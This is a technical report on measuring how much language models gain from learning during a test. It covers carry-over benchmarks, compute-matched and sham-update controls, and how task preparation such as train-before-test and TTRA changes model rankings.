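Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from each household. For 200 items in chains of 20 with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 200 results are as informative as about 69 independent ones. The last column below gives the standard error of a 60% score on 200 items.

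| Chain length m | Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reset after every item) | – | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 0.02 | 145 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 0.1 | 69 | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 0.3 | 30 | 9.0 points |
| 200 (no reset) | 0.1 | 10 | 15.8 points |

Even a weak correlation makes the score much less precise when the chains are long. The formula is a simplification, since neighbouring items are probably more closely related than distant ones, and ρ is rarely known in advance. The evaluator can estimate ρ from how much whole chains differ from each other, but only after running more than one. Running the same items again in new orders helps average out randomness in the learning process, but it doesn't replace a larger variety of items.

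### Benchmarks that score the learning

Several benchmarks from 2026 are designed to measure carry-over. Their published results so far come from systems with frozen weights that learn through saved text, such as notes or a long conversation history. This report calls these results frozen scores with carry-over. The designs would work equally well for systems that update their weights.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that a system can discover as it works through them. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

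Every system takes each task in two conditions, once keeping its history and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain on a problem is the difference between the two rewards, so a problem that is easy for the system in both conditions adds nothing. To combine tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (R_kept − R_reset) / (R_max − R_reset)

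R_kept and R_reset are the average rewards in the two conditions, and R_max is the highest possible average. The normalised reward has the same form but uses one fixed baseline for everybody, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without any history. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs per task, with the order of problems varied in some cases:

| System | Normalised reward | Normalised gain |
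|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 22.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE, a dedicated memory system | 4.6% | 8.6% |

The best system captured about a quarter of the available improvement using the simplest method, keeping everything in the context window. ACE cost about twice as much to run and gained a third as much. The notepad row shows why the gain should be read alongside the reward. Sonnet improved a good deal relative to its own fresh starts, but its final performance was barely above that of GPT-5.4 with no history. A large gain can also come from a weak baseline. On the database task, the system that started afresh often scored zero, and much of the measured gain came from avoiding those failures.

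Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights, though they hope to add some. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than April. In its averages, which differ slightly from the paper's, Sonnet with full history and Claude Code tie at a gain of 24.1%.

A small gain may mean that the system learns badly, or that the test offered little to learn. To address this, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, compare controlled task sequences, designed so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, with naive sequences that aren't designed this way. Across coding, research and reasoning tasks, the difference between good and bad memory designs barely showed on the naive sequences but was clearer on the controlled ones. Memory often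 helped little on the naive sequences and sometimes made performance worse. A gain on a controlled sequence is therefore good evidence that a system can learn, but it probably overstates the benefit on an ordinary mix of work. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, working through the subtasks in sequence generally helped, but the size of the gain varied widely between models and domains.

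In EBR-bench, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, a model repeatedly plays the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game with 21 objectives, and keeps notes between attempts. The results changed quickly during 2026. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat over up to 30 attempts, far below an expert's 20 objectives.

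Later that month Epoch AI introduced a more careful measure, described on its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page. The model plays ten times, knowing that only the last two attempts count, and gets the better of those two scores. In a separate run it plays only twice, and both attempts count. The learning score is the better score from the ten-attempt run minus the better score from the two-attempt run. Both runs take the better of two attempts, so the difference doesn't come from having more chances at a lucky result. People can't forget the game and start again, so for them Epoch AI subtracts the better of their first two scores from the better of their last two. This may slightly overstate their learning, because they knew that the first attempts did not count.

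At first the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models two or three. The July conclusion is therefore out of date, although Generality Labs argued in an outside audit that the setup still draws out less learning than the models are capable of. Epoch AI no longer publishes charts of the learning scores. Its public leaderboard ranks models by final score, which combines what they could do at the start with what they learned.

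OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made a large but narrow improvement. Its scores jumped when it worked out how to exploit a single card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty, a tactic the best human player had used too. In September Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning than the discovery of one trick. It checked several other leading models and found that the ban did not significantly change their scores.

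## Separating the effect of the update from the effect of extra computation

Training a model before each answer takes a lot of computation, and frozen models also score higher with more computation. Some of the gain from training during a test may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the change in weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the term test-time scaling for extra computation with frozen weights, such as sampling more answers, reasoning for longer or running more rounds of checking.

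A compute-matched control is a frozen run that gets as much computation as the adapted run. Its score, S_control, splits the adaptation gain in two:

S_adapted − S_frozen = (S_control − S_frozen) + (S_adapted − S_control)

The first bracket is how much the extra computation raises the frozen model's score, and the second is how much the update adds to that. Model A from the earlier example scored 42% frozen and 58% adapted. If it scores 53% with frozen weights and the larger budget, the update accounts for only 5 points of the 16-point gain. If it scores 60%, the developer would have gotten a higher score by using the larger budget without an update.

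Some studies lack this control. Lu and Kankanhalli compare their adapter-choosing system with a single frozen answer per question, so its 25-point gain combines the effects of the update and the extra computation. They also measured how much computation each update method uses, and found that a moderate penalty on computation reduced that amount by about 30% and slightly raised the average score.

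### Counting the operations

Computation is usually measured in arithmetic operations. A model with N weights uses about 2N operations to generate a token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, according to the standard estimates in *DATE-LM* (2025). It takes three times as many because training needs three matrix products per layer, while generation needs one. According to *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025), the first product computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the layer below, and the third computes the gradient for the layer's own weights.

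Low-rank training skips the third product for the frozen weights, which leaves about 4N, plus a little for the adapter. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) counts 4N + 6N_a per token, where N_a is the number of weights in the adapter.

Suppose a model with 8 billion weights trains on 100,000 token passes for each task, perhaps 20,000 tokens of exercises read five times. Full training costs

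6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

Generating one token takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ floating-point operations, so the same amount of compute could generate 300,000 tokens, or 100 extra answers of 3,000 tokens each. Low-rank training uses as much compute as generating 200,000 tokens, or about 67 answers. If the adapter has a sixteenth as many weights as the model, this rises to about 73 answers.

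The number of extra answers k that the control should get for each question is

k = cT / (2Lm)

where c is 6 or 4, T is the number of training token passes, L is the length of an answer in tokens, and m is the number of questions the system answers before it resets the weights. The size of the model cancels out, but m makes a big difference. An adapter that serves one ARC puzzle should face a control with 67 extra answers. If the same training serves 240 questions, as a BIG-Bench Hard adapter can, the control gets only about 830 extra tokens per question.

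The formula leaves out the computation needed for attention, which grows with the length of the text, and for producing the training data. Producing the data takes a lot of computation in TTRL, which samples 64 responses to each question in every pass and trains on 32 of them. If the training changes every weight, training on each response takes as much computation as generating three, so one pass uses the equivalent of 64 + 3 × 32 = 160 generated responses per question. Over 80 passes on AIME, that comes to 12,800 responses per question. A vote over 64 responses from the frozen model would use 0.5% as much computation.

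### Matching by operations, tokens, time or money

Equalizing operations is only one way to match a budget. In the example, suppose the low-rank training takes 20 seconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second, so an answer takes a minute.

| What the control matches | Extra answers for the frozen model |
|---|---|
| Operations | 67 |
| Tokens processed | 33 |
| Money, if a training token costs half as much as a generated one | 17 |
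| Time, writing one answer at a time | A third of one answer |
| Time, writing answers in parallel | As many as the hardware can hold |

Measuring computation by time gives such different results from counting operations because a processor can train on all the tokens of a text at once but has to write an answer one token at a time. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on about 6,000 tokens in 1.9 seconds. Their model needed 2.8 milliseconds to write a token, so it could have written about 700 in that time. But even a single low-rank training pass over 6,000 tokens takes as many operations as writing 12,000 tokens, roughly 18 times as many. With enough processors, though, a model can write a hundred answers in parallel, while each training step has to wait for the one before.

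Low-rank training can also take longer even when it uses fewer operations. Ko timed three models with up to 1.5 billion weights on an Nvidia A100. In all six measurements, a low-rank training step took 11% to 47% longer than a full one, because the processor handles the small adapter matrices one after another. If the update switched to low-rank training, a control matched on operations would therefore shrink from 100 answers to 67, while one matched on time would grow. Larger models may behave differently. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, low-rank training reached the same skill level as full training with 5% to 15% less computation but 13% to 56% more steps. Each setting was run only once.

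The number of operations is the best basis for a scientific claim about the update's effect, because it doesn't depend on prices or on how many processors someone owns. The amount of money spent is more useful to a buyer, and contests such as those on ARC cap it. Time matters most to a user waiting for an answer, and it is the usual limit in tests for people.

### Four controls

An evaluator can spend the control's budget in several ways, and each addresses a different explanation of the gain.

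| Control | Explanation it rules out if the adapted run still scores higher |
|---|---|
| More answers, with a vote or a checker | The frozen model could already solve the task with more attempts |
| Longer reasoning | The model only needed more time on the problem |
| The training examples in the context | The examples were enough, without a change in weights |
| A sham update on another task's data | Any training of this kind would have helped |

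### More answers and a vote

Voting over many answers is the simplest control, but sampling more answers can raise its accuracy only so far. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of answers grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sampling more answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong. But 30% is enough for the right answer to win if each wrong answer comes up less often than that.

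If a program can check the answers, one right answer is enough. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will produce at least one right answer in 100 attempts 63% of the time, although a vote among the attempts would almost certainly miss it.

These two rules give very different results in practice. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on competition mathematics. Voting over 64 answers raised one version's accuracy only from 21.9% to 23.9%. For another version, trained on final answers without worked solutions, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 15.8% with one attempt to 59.8% with 64. Training designed for 64 attempts raised the 64-attempt score to 67.6% but lowered the single-attempt score to 13.5%. A frozen model's strength as a control therefore depends on how its developer trained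 it.

On some tasks, voting is too weak to be a useful control. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), voting added 8.5 points in mathematics but very little on open-ended questions, because nearly all of the model's answers to a given question meant the same thing. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents chose each action on a website by voting. Increasing the number of candidate actions from one to 20 lowered success on one benchmark from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because similar actions with different wording split the vote.

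Wu and colleagues ran one of the fullest matched comparisons so far. Their system takes eight attempted solutions to a problem, written by several models, and trains a low-rank adapter on all of them. The adapted model then answers from the question alone. These are average scores on ten mathematics and science benchmarks with a model of 1.7 billion weights:

| Method | Computation | At most 3 of 8 attempts right | No attempt right |
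|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 8 answers | 0.67× | 22.7% | 0% |
| Vote over 18 answers | 1.50× | 22.6% | 0% |
| Best of 10, chosen by a reward model | 0.99× | 24.5% | 0% |
| Best of 10, chosen by a model that scores reasoning steps | 0.99× | 29.1% | 0% |
| Two rounds of rewriting the attempts | 1.00× | 17.9% | 5.4% |
| Update on the 8 attempts | 1.00× | 35.4% | 23.6% |

The update clearly did something that more voting could not, scoring 12.8 points higher than the larger vote. That advantage would be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems, because the researchers tested the update on sets of attempts in which right answers were rare or absent, where voting does worst. Wu and colleagues point out that a simple vote can already score 100% when at least four of the eight attempts are right.

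Much of the advantage also depends on earlier preparation. Wu and colleagues had trained the adapter's starting weights on thousands of mathematics problems, with solutions from stronger models, so that later updates would be useful. They repeated the test on four of the benchmarks with an unprepared adapter. When a few attempts were right, the update averaged about 6% with the unprepared adapter and 29% with the prepared one, compared with 24% for voting over eight answers. They also trained a model on the same problems and solutions to read the attempts in its context, and kept it frozen during the test. It scored 10.2%, but the same model scored 17.2% without the training, so it is a weak control.

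Longer reasoning was a stronger baseline. A frozen model that reasoned for up to 16,000 tokens, without seeing any attempts, averaged 28.5%. The update scored 7 points higher than that when some attempts were right and 5 points lower when all were wrong. By the 2N rule, reasoning for that long takes about a twentieth of the update's total compute, not counting attention.

### Searching with a reliable checker

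*TTT-Discover* is a method for problems where a program can score every attempt and only the best one matters. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies it to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 rounds per problem, the model makes 512 attempts and the system uses their scores to update a low-rank adapter. The training favours the best attempts over a high average score. The system also keeps earlier solutions and gives promising ones back to the model to improve.

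The frozen control made 25,600 attempts, as many as *TTT-Discover*, and started each one from scratch. On an Erdős problem in combinatorics, where the aim is to prove as low an upper bound as possible, the control reached 0.380906 and *TTT-Discover* reached 0.380876. The previous record was 0.380924, so frozen sampling alone broke it. In a programming contest on designing fishing nets, the control scored 554,171 points and *TTT-Discover* scored 567,062, just above the best human entry.

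The control in these comparisons neither updates its weights nor reuses earlier solutions, so the comparisons can't separate the effects of the two. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated them on a task that required writing fast code for a matrix operation on a graphics processor. The table shows the running time of the best program in microseconds. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

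| | Every attempt from scratch | Reusing earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Updated weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Updating the weights without reusing earlier solutions cut the time by 1.5%. When the system also reused earlier solutions, updating cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human program. Reuse with frozen weights achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement from 5,352 to 1,203, but a reader who saw only those two figures might credit all of it to training. The kind of update also mattered, since ordinary training for a good average result, combined with reuse, reached only 1,986. Each figure is for the best program from a single run, so small differences mean little.

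The fairest control here is a frozen model that reuses its solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such a system, OpenEvolve, on removing noise from measurements of gene activity, and gave it as many attempts as *TTT-Discover*. On two datasets, OpenEvolve scored 0.70 and 0.71, *TTT-Discover* scored 0.71 and 0.73, and sampling from scratch scored 0.62 and 0.65. OpenEvolve could probably have done better, because its long prompts caused many of its attempts to run out of space.

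A run with updates also uses more operations than a control with the same number of attempts. One low-rank training pass over a token takes twice as many operations as generating it, so a control matched by operations would get about 76,800 attempts, three times as many. With reuse but no updates, the best result stopped improving during the run, which suggests that tripling the attempts would not have closed the gap, but nobody has tested this. A complete run of *TTT-Discover* cost around $500 per problem, or about two cents per attempt.

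In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) reached a negative conclusion about updates, using the same model and similar tasks. Barnes first trained the model on 80 programming tasks for graphics processors. The model then had 320 attempts at five new tasks, which it either made independently while frozen or used for a handful of updates. The main result is 90% for frozen sampling and 30.6% for updating.

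Those two figures measure different things. The 90% is the share of 20 tasks on which at least one of the frozen model's 64 attempts was correct and faster than the standard code. The 30.6% is the share of the updated model's individual attempts that were correct and faster, on five of those tasks. The frozen model's share on the same five tasks was 39.8%. On a second set of five tasks, the share was 36.9% for the frozen model and 16.3% for the updated model.

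On the second set, most of the gap between the frozen run and the adaptation run existed before any update. Barnes reports that the adaptation run scored 17.5% before its first update, 19.4 points below the frozen run, even though the weights were still identical. The update then lowered the score by about one point. On the first set, the updated score had a standard deviation of 11.3 points across three runs. These results are good reason to doubt that one to five plain updates help, but weak evidence that they do much harm.

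The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Barnes allowed 64 attempts per task, 1/400 as many as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and used neither reuse nor training that favours the best attempts. In *TTT-Discover*, updating without reuse also hardly helped. Barnes limits the finding to runs on a fixed budget and leaves open whether longer runs with better methods would avoid the problem.

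Updates can also store some of the results of a search. In *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026), robots did 10.1 points better when they considered several candidate actions. After training on the results, they did 6.9 points better with a single candidate and no checker. Combining the training with several candidates added little more, so adding the separate gains from updating and extra sampling can overstate their combined effect.

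### The same examples in the context

A frozen model can read the training examples instead of training on them. This takes 2N operations per token, half as many as one low-rank training pass. In the worked example, reading the 20,000 tokens of exercises once would leave enough of the budget for 60 extra answers, if the system stores the result and reuses it for all of them.

The number and choice of examples affect how strong this control is. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Accuracy rose with more examples and levelled off at 50 to 70 per category (roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total). Shuffling the same examples changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Examples similar to the question worked best when there were few, but random selection held up better as the number grew.

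Adding more examples to the prompt sometimes lowers a model's score. On graduate-level science questions, a larger Llama model improved with up to four worked solutions and then got worse. In translation, even many examples helped only slightly. An evaluator who picks one arbitrary prompt could therefore underestimate the frozen model, and should tune the examples as carefully as the update. Upasani and colleagues call their method test-time adaptation, but the weights never change, so their results are scores for a frozen model. They did not test an update on the same examples.

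In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, frozen models that read eight wrong attempts scored 4.0% with short reasoning and 13.0% with longer reasoning (twice the output limit), while the updated model scored 23.6%. The update took 25 seconds per problem, including the answer, and the longer reasoning took 55 seconds.

This control isn't always possible. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated an earlier study of training on nearest neighbours. For each test text, the system finds the 20 most similar texts in a large collection, takes one training step on each, and then predicts the test text. After these updates, the smallest model, GPT-2, needed 51% as many bits as before to encode computer code, and 68% as many for European Parliament proceedings. But its context window in these tests was 1,024 tokens, far too short to hold 20 long neighbours.

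The original study reported that training on the neighbours beat putting them in the context. Zhou and colleagues did not check this claim because the published code did not directly support the comparison. They also ran no compute-matched control. Their results confirm that the whole procedure works, but they don't show how much of the gain requires changing the weights.

Their measurements show how long such a procedure can take. On the same type of processor, GPT-2 took 13 seconds per encyclopedia text and 733 seconds per book. On mathematics, two larger models took 93 and 130 seconds per item, though on different processors. The times include about 5 seconds to find the neighbours, compared with 1.35 seconds in the original study, which had much more memory. A time-matched control based on the slower system would give the frozen model more time for reasons unrelated to the update.

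### Sham updates

A sham update, like a sham operation in medicine, copies everything about the treatment except the part that is supposed to work. The system trains for the same number of steps, on the same amount of text and with the same settings, but the text comes from another task. For an ARC puzzle, the evaluator could train the model on a different puzzle's demonstrations.

A sham update is a useful control because part of a gain may come from prior repair, such as learning the expected answer format, rather than from better skill at the task. If a model scores 42% frozen, 50% after a sham update and 58% after the real one, prior repair probably accounts for about half of the 16-point gain.

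Wu and colleagues ran several controls of this kind. In one, the system trained eight separate adapters, each on one attempt, and took a vote over their answers. When all eight attempts were wrong, this method scored 10.3 points lower than a single adapter trained on all eight, even though it used the same attempts and as much computation for adaptation. Training on repetitions of the question or on material from other problems did worse still, so neither explains the gain.

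A sham update can also lower a model's score, which makes the real update look good by comparison. For a sham update, Barnes took a model updated on the first set of tasks and tested it on the second set, where it succeeded in 7.5% of attempts. The model with the real update succeeded in 16.3%, but the frozen model succeeded in 17.5%. An evaluator who compared only the real and sham updates would have concluded that training helped, so the frozen score should be reported alongside the sham score.

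### When the question is the highest reachable score

Someone who wants to know the most a system can achieve may reasonably object to requiring equal computation, and has no reason to subtract the control's gain from the adapted score. *TTT-Discover* found a program faster than the best human entrant's, and the program is just as fast whether the improvement came from new weights or from a larger budget. At $500 per problem, many people could afford to repeat the run.

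Frozen runs are still necessary, because the highest reachable score with a budget C is the best result from any procedure:

S_max(C) = max over procedures a of S_a(C)

A good estimate of the highest score a model can reach requires serious attempts both with and without updates, each with its own best harness. A poorly chosen update can leave a model scoring below its frozen version, as SEAL did in mathematics in Lu and Kankanhalli's tests, and an evaluator who tried only that update would underestimate what the model can do.

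Testing several budgets also helps show whether more computation could replace the update. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with voting stayed near 22.5% as the budget more than doubled. On problems where every attempt was wrong, accuracy with updates rose from 15.2% with two attempts to 26.5% with 16, using about seven times the computation. If the frozen model's accuracy stays flat as the budget grows, a bigger budget for the same method is unlikely to close the gap. If it is still rising, as it was in Ousherovitch and Tewari's experiments when a problem counted as solved if any of 64 answers was right, the update may only reach the same result with less computation. In that case, people who can't change the weights could also reach it by running more attempts.

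## Ranking models that have had unequal preparation

Leaderboards usually rank models from different developers by their frozen scores. Freezing the weights during the test doesn't remove differences in the models' earlier training. One developer may have trained a model on hundreds of thousands of multiple-choice questions before releasing it, while another used none. If an evaluator then trains the second model during the test, some of its gain may come from the kind of training the first model had before its release.

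### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this kind of practice training on the test task, meaning any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data to the training text or choose the mix of text by its effect on benchmark scores. The term doesn't cover training on the test questions themselves, which researchers agree is a violation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and doubt that anyone could detect or ban it.

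They tested 56 base models, which have had the long first stage of training on text (pre-training) but no later fine-tuning. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and have between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models from before and after November 2023 at equal pre-training compute, they fitted the equation

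score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the model's pre-training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c marks the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of being newer.

They adjusted for this by giving every model the same task fine-tuning and then fitting the equation again. For MMLU, each model trained on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, each trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The first row below shows how the gap between newer and older models changed.

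| Gap at equal pre-training compute | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models | 7.3 points | 0.5 points | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with task fine-tuning against the same models without it | 8.6 points | 0.6 points | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The newer models' advantage disappeared because the older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, while many newer ones barely improved. To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals (second row). The gap was much like the one between newer and older models, and it disappeared after both groups received further task fine-tuning.

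In the same study, a classifier given only a model's compute and score could tell newer models from older ones 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, it was right only about 52% of the time on either benchmark, when guessing would give 50%. Comparing an adapted older model with a frozen newer one can be fairer than comparing two frozen scores, even though it looks unfair.

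Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers scored each model by which answer it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead shrank to 0.8 points. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense normally scored this way, newer models had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the test as multiple choice, when their lead became 11.4 points. Memorised test questions would not explain why the lead depends on the format.

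The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as the format. The adjustment shows that older models can catch up when given the same practice, but a user with school mathematics problems would still get better answers from the newer models as released.

The adjustment also works less well when the training data differ from the test. Most of the training questions had four answer options, while MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten. On that test, the adjustment only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options as well, it reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remaining lead was not statistically significant.

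### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, models score no better than guessing up to a certain scale and then improve quickly, which is called emergence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this scale depends on preparation. Without task fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pre-training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed only 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. In the Pythia family of open models, this is roughly the difference between a model with 6.9 billion weights and one with 410 million.

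MMLU scores also became easier to predict from compute. A straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the fine-tuning and 95% after it. Other researchers have argued that emergence comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That can't fully explain the sharp rise in MMLU scores, which remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave partial credit.

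A frozen score at the level of guessing is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge a benchmark is meant to test, because the model may have the knowledge but be bad at the format. Small models, for instance, tend to choose option A too often.

### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general way of ranking models, which they call train-before-test. For each benchmark, the evaluator takes these steps:

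1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train a low-rank adapter for each model on the same training set, with five passes over the data. Do this separately with three learning rates.
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on the validation set.
4. Score those versions on the test set and rank the models.

Trying several learning rates matters because a single rate could suit some models better than others. The procedure gives every model an adapted score and, unlike TTRL, never uses the test questions to update the model. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 61 models with up to 14 billion weights on 24 benchmarks, or 1,464 model-benchmark pairs. They used the frozen score in the rare cases where training didn't help.

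To find out whether different benchmarks rank the models similarly, they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Both put A above B and C, but they order B and C differently. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The value of τ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

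The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 with frozen scores and 0.76 after train-before-test, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks place in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so it rose from 76% to 88%. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

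Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that a ranking is right. If every benchmark simply ranked the models by size, τ would be 1. Size does explain much of the result, as the figures for models of similar size show:

| Models compared | Average τ, frozen | Average τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion weights | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
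| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Train-before-test improved agreement in every group, so differences in model size don't fully explain its benefit. But a buyer choosing between models with 7 to 8 billion weights would still find that two benchmarks rank more than a third of the pairs differently. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

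They argue that the agreement reflects the models themselves and isn't created by the fine-tuning. They ranked the frozen base models by how well each predicted ordinary text, and this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average τ of 0.78. This is good evidence, although size probably contributes to the agreement too, because larger models also tend to predict text better. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

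### Preparing models on the test questions

Many tests, including AIME, have no official training set, and the choice of a substitute can change the score a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

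Test-time reinforcement learning alignment (TTRA) is a proposed method that instead prepares each model on the test's own questions, in two stages. In the first, the model practises repeatedly on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format. The second applies TTRL, with its majority vote, to the unlabelled test questions. On MATH-500, the choice of problem for the first stage changed the score by less than one point.

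Wang and Heckel used TTRA to re-examine claims about mathematical reasoning. Several research groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported scores averaging 27 points above the base model. After TTRA, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had been trained on a stronger model's output, kept their advantage.

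The 27 points come from other groups' papers, whereas Wang and Heckel measured the scores after TTRA themselves. Different prompts and token limits may therefore explain part of the change. Their results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a fine-tuned version of it give some idea of how much:

| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after TTRA | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after TTRA |
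|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |

The gap between the two models on MATH-500 narrowed mostly because the base model gained about 40 points. The fine-tuned model's score also fell by nearly 4 points, perhaps because the conditions were different. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, the remaining gap is only 2.9 points, but the fine-tuned model solves almost a third more problems than the base model.

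According to Wang and Heckel, many published gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. The evidence favours this explanation for much of the gain, since the base model saw only one correct answer and a score of 0.6% suggests a problem with the format. Zuo and colleagues' results with TTRL also support it. The models that kept their lead had learned from a stronger model's output, which contains information that a base model can't get by voting among its own answers. An alternative explanation is that the original fine-tuning taught a real skill and TTRA taught the base model the same skill, since the second stage is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics.

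Wang and Heckel checked whether the scores also apply to new questions by adapting models on 250 of the MATH-500 questions and scoring them on the other 250. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves. The models in this check had at most 3 billion weights, and the result may not hold for much smaller sets of questions, which a model would see more often.

Like task fine-tuning, TTRA can make rankings more consistent. The correlation between models' results on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. In one comparison, TTRA took 6.6 times as long as a frozen evaluation, while task fine-tuning took 32 times as long. The fine-tuning used two large mathematics datasets, and a smaller training set would have narrowed the difference.

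The first stage is sometimes essential. On a test with four possible diagnoses, a small Qwen model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25%. A ranking based on that run would have put the model near the bottom because the procedure failed. Wang and Heckel also warn that voting is unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs can look different.

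### When adaptation changes the order

Let F be a model's frozen score and g its adaptation gain. The difference between two adapted scores is then

(F_B + g_B) − (F_A + g_A) = (F_B − F_A) + (g_B − g_A)

If the gains are equal, the last bracket is zero and B's lead stays the same. If B is ahead with frozen weights, A overtakes it only when

g_A − g_B > F_B − F_A

In the example from the start of this report, model A scored 42% and model B scored 50% when frozen. If the update adds 6 points to each, B still leads by 8. If A gains 16 points and B gains 5, A leads by 58% to 55%.

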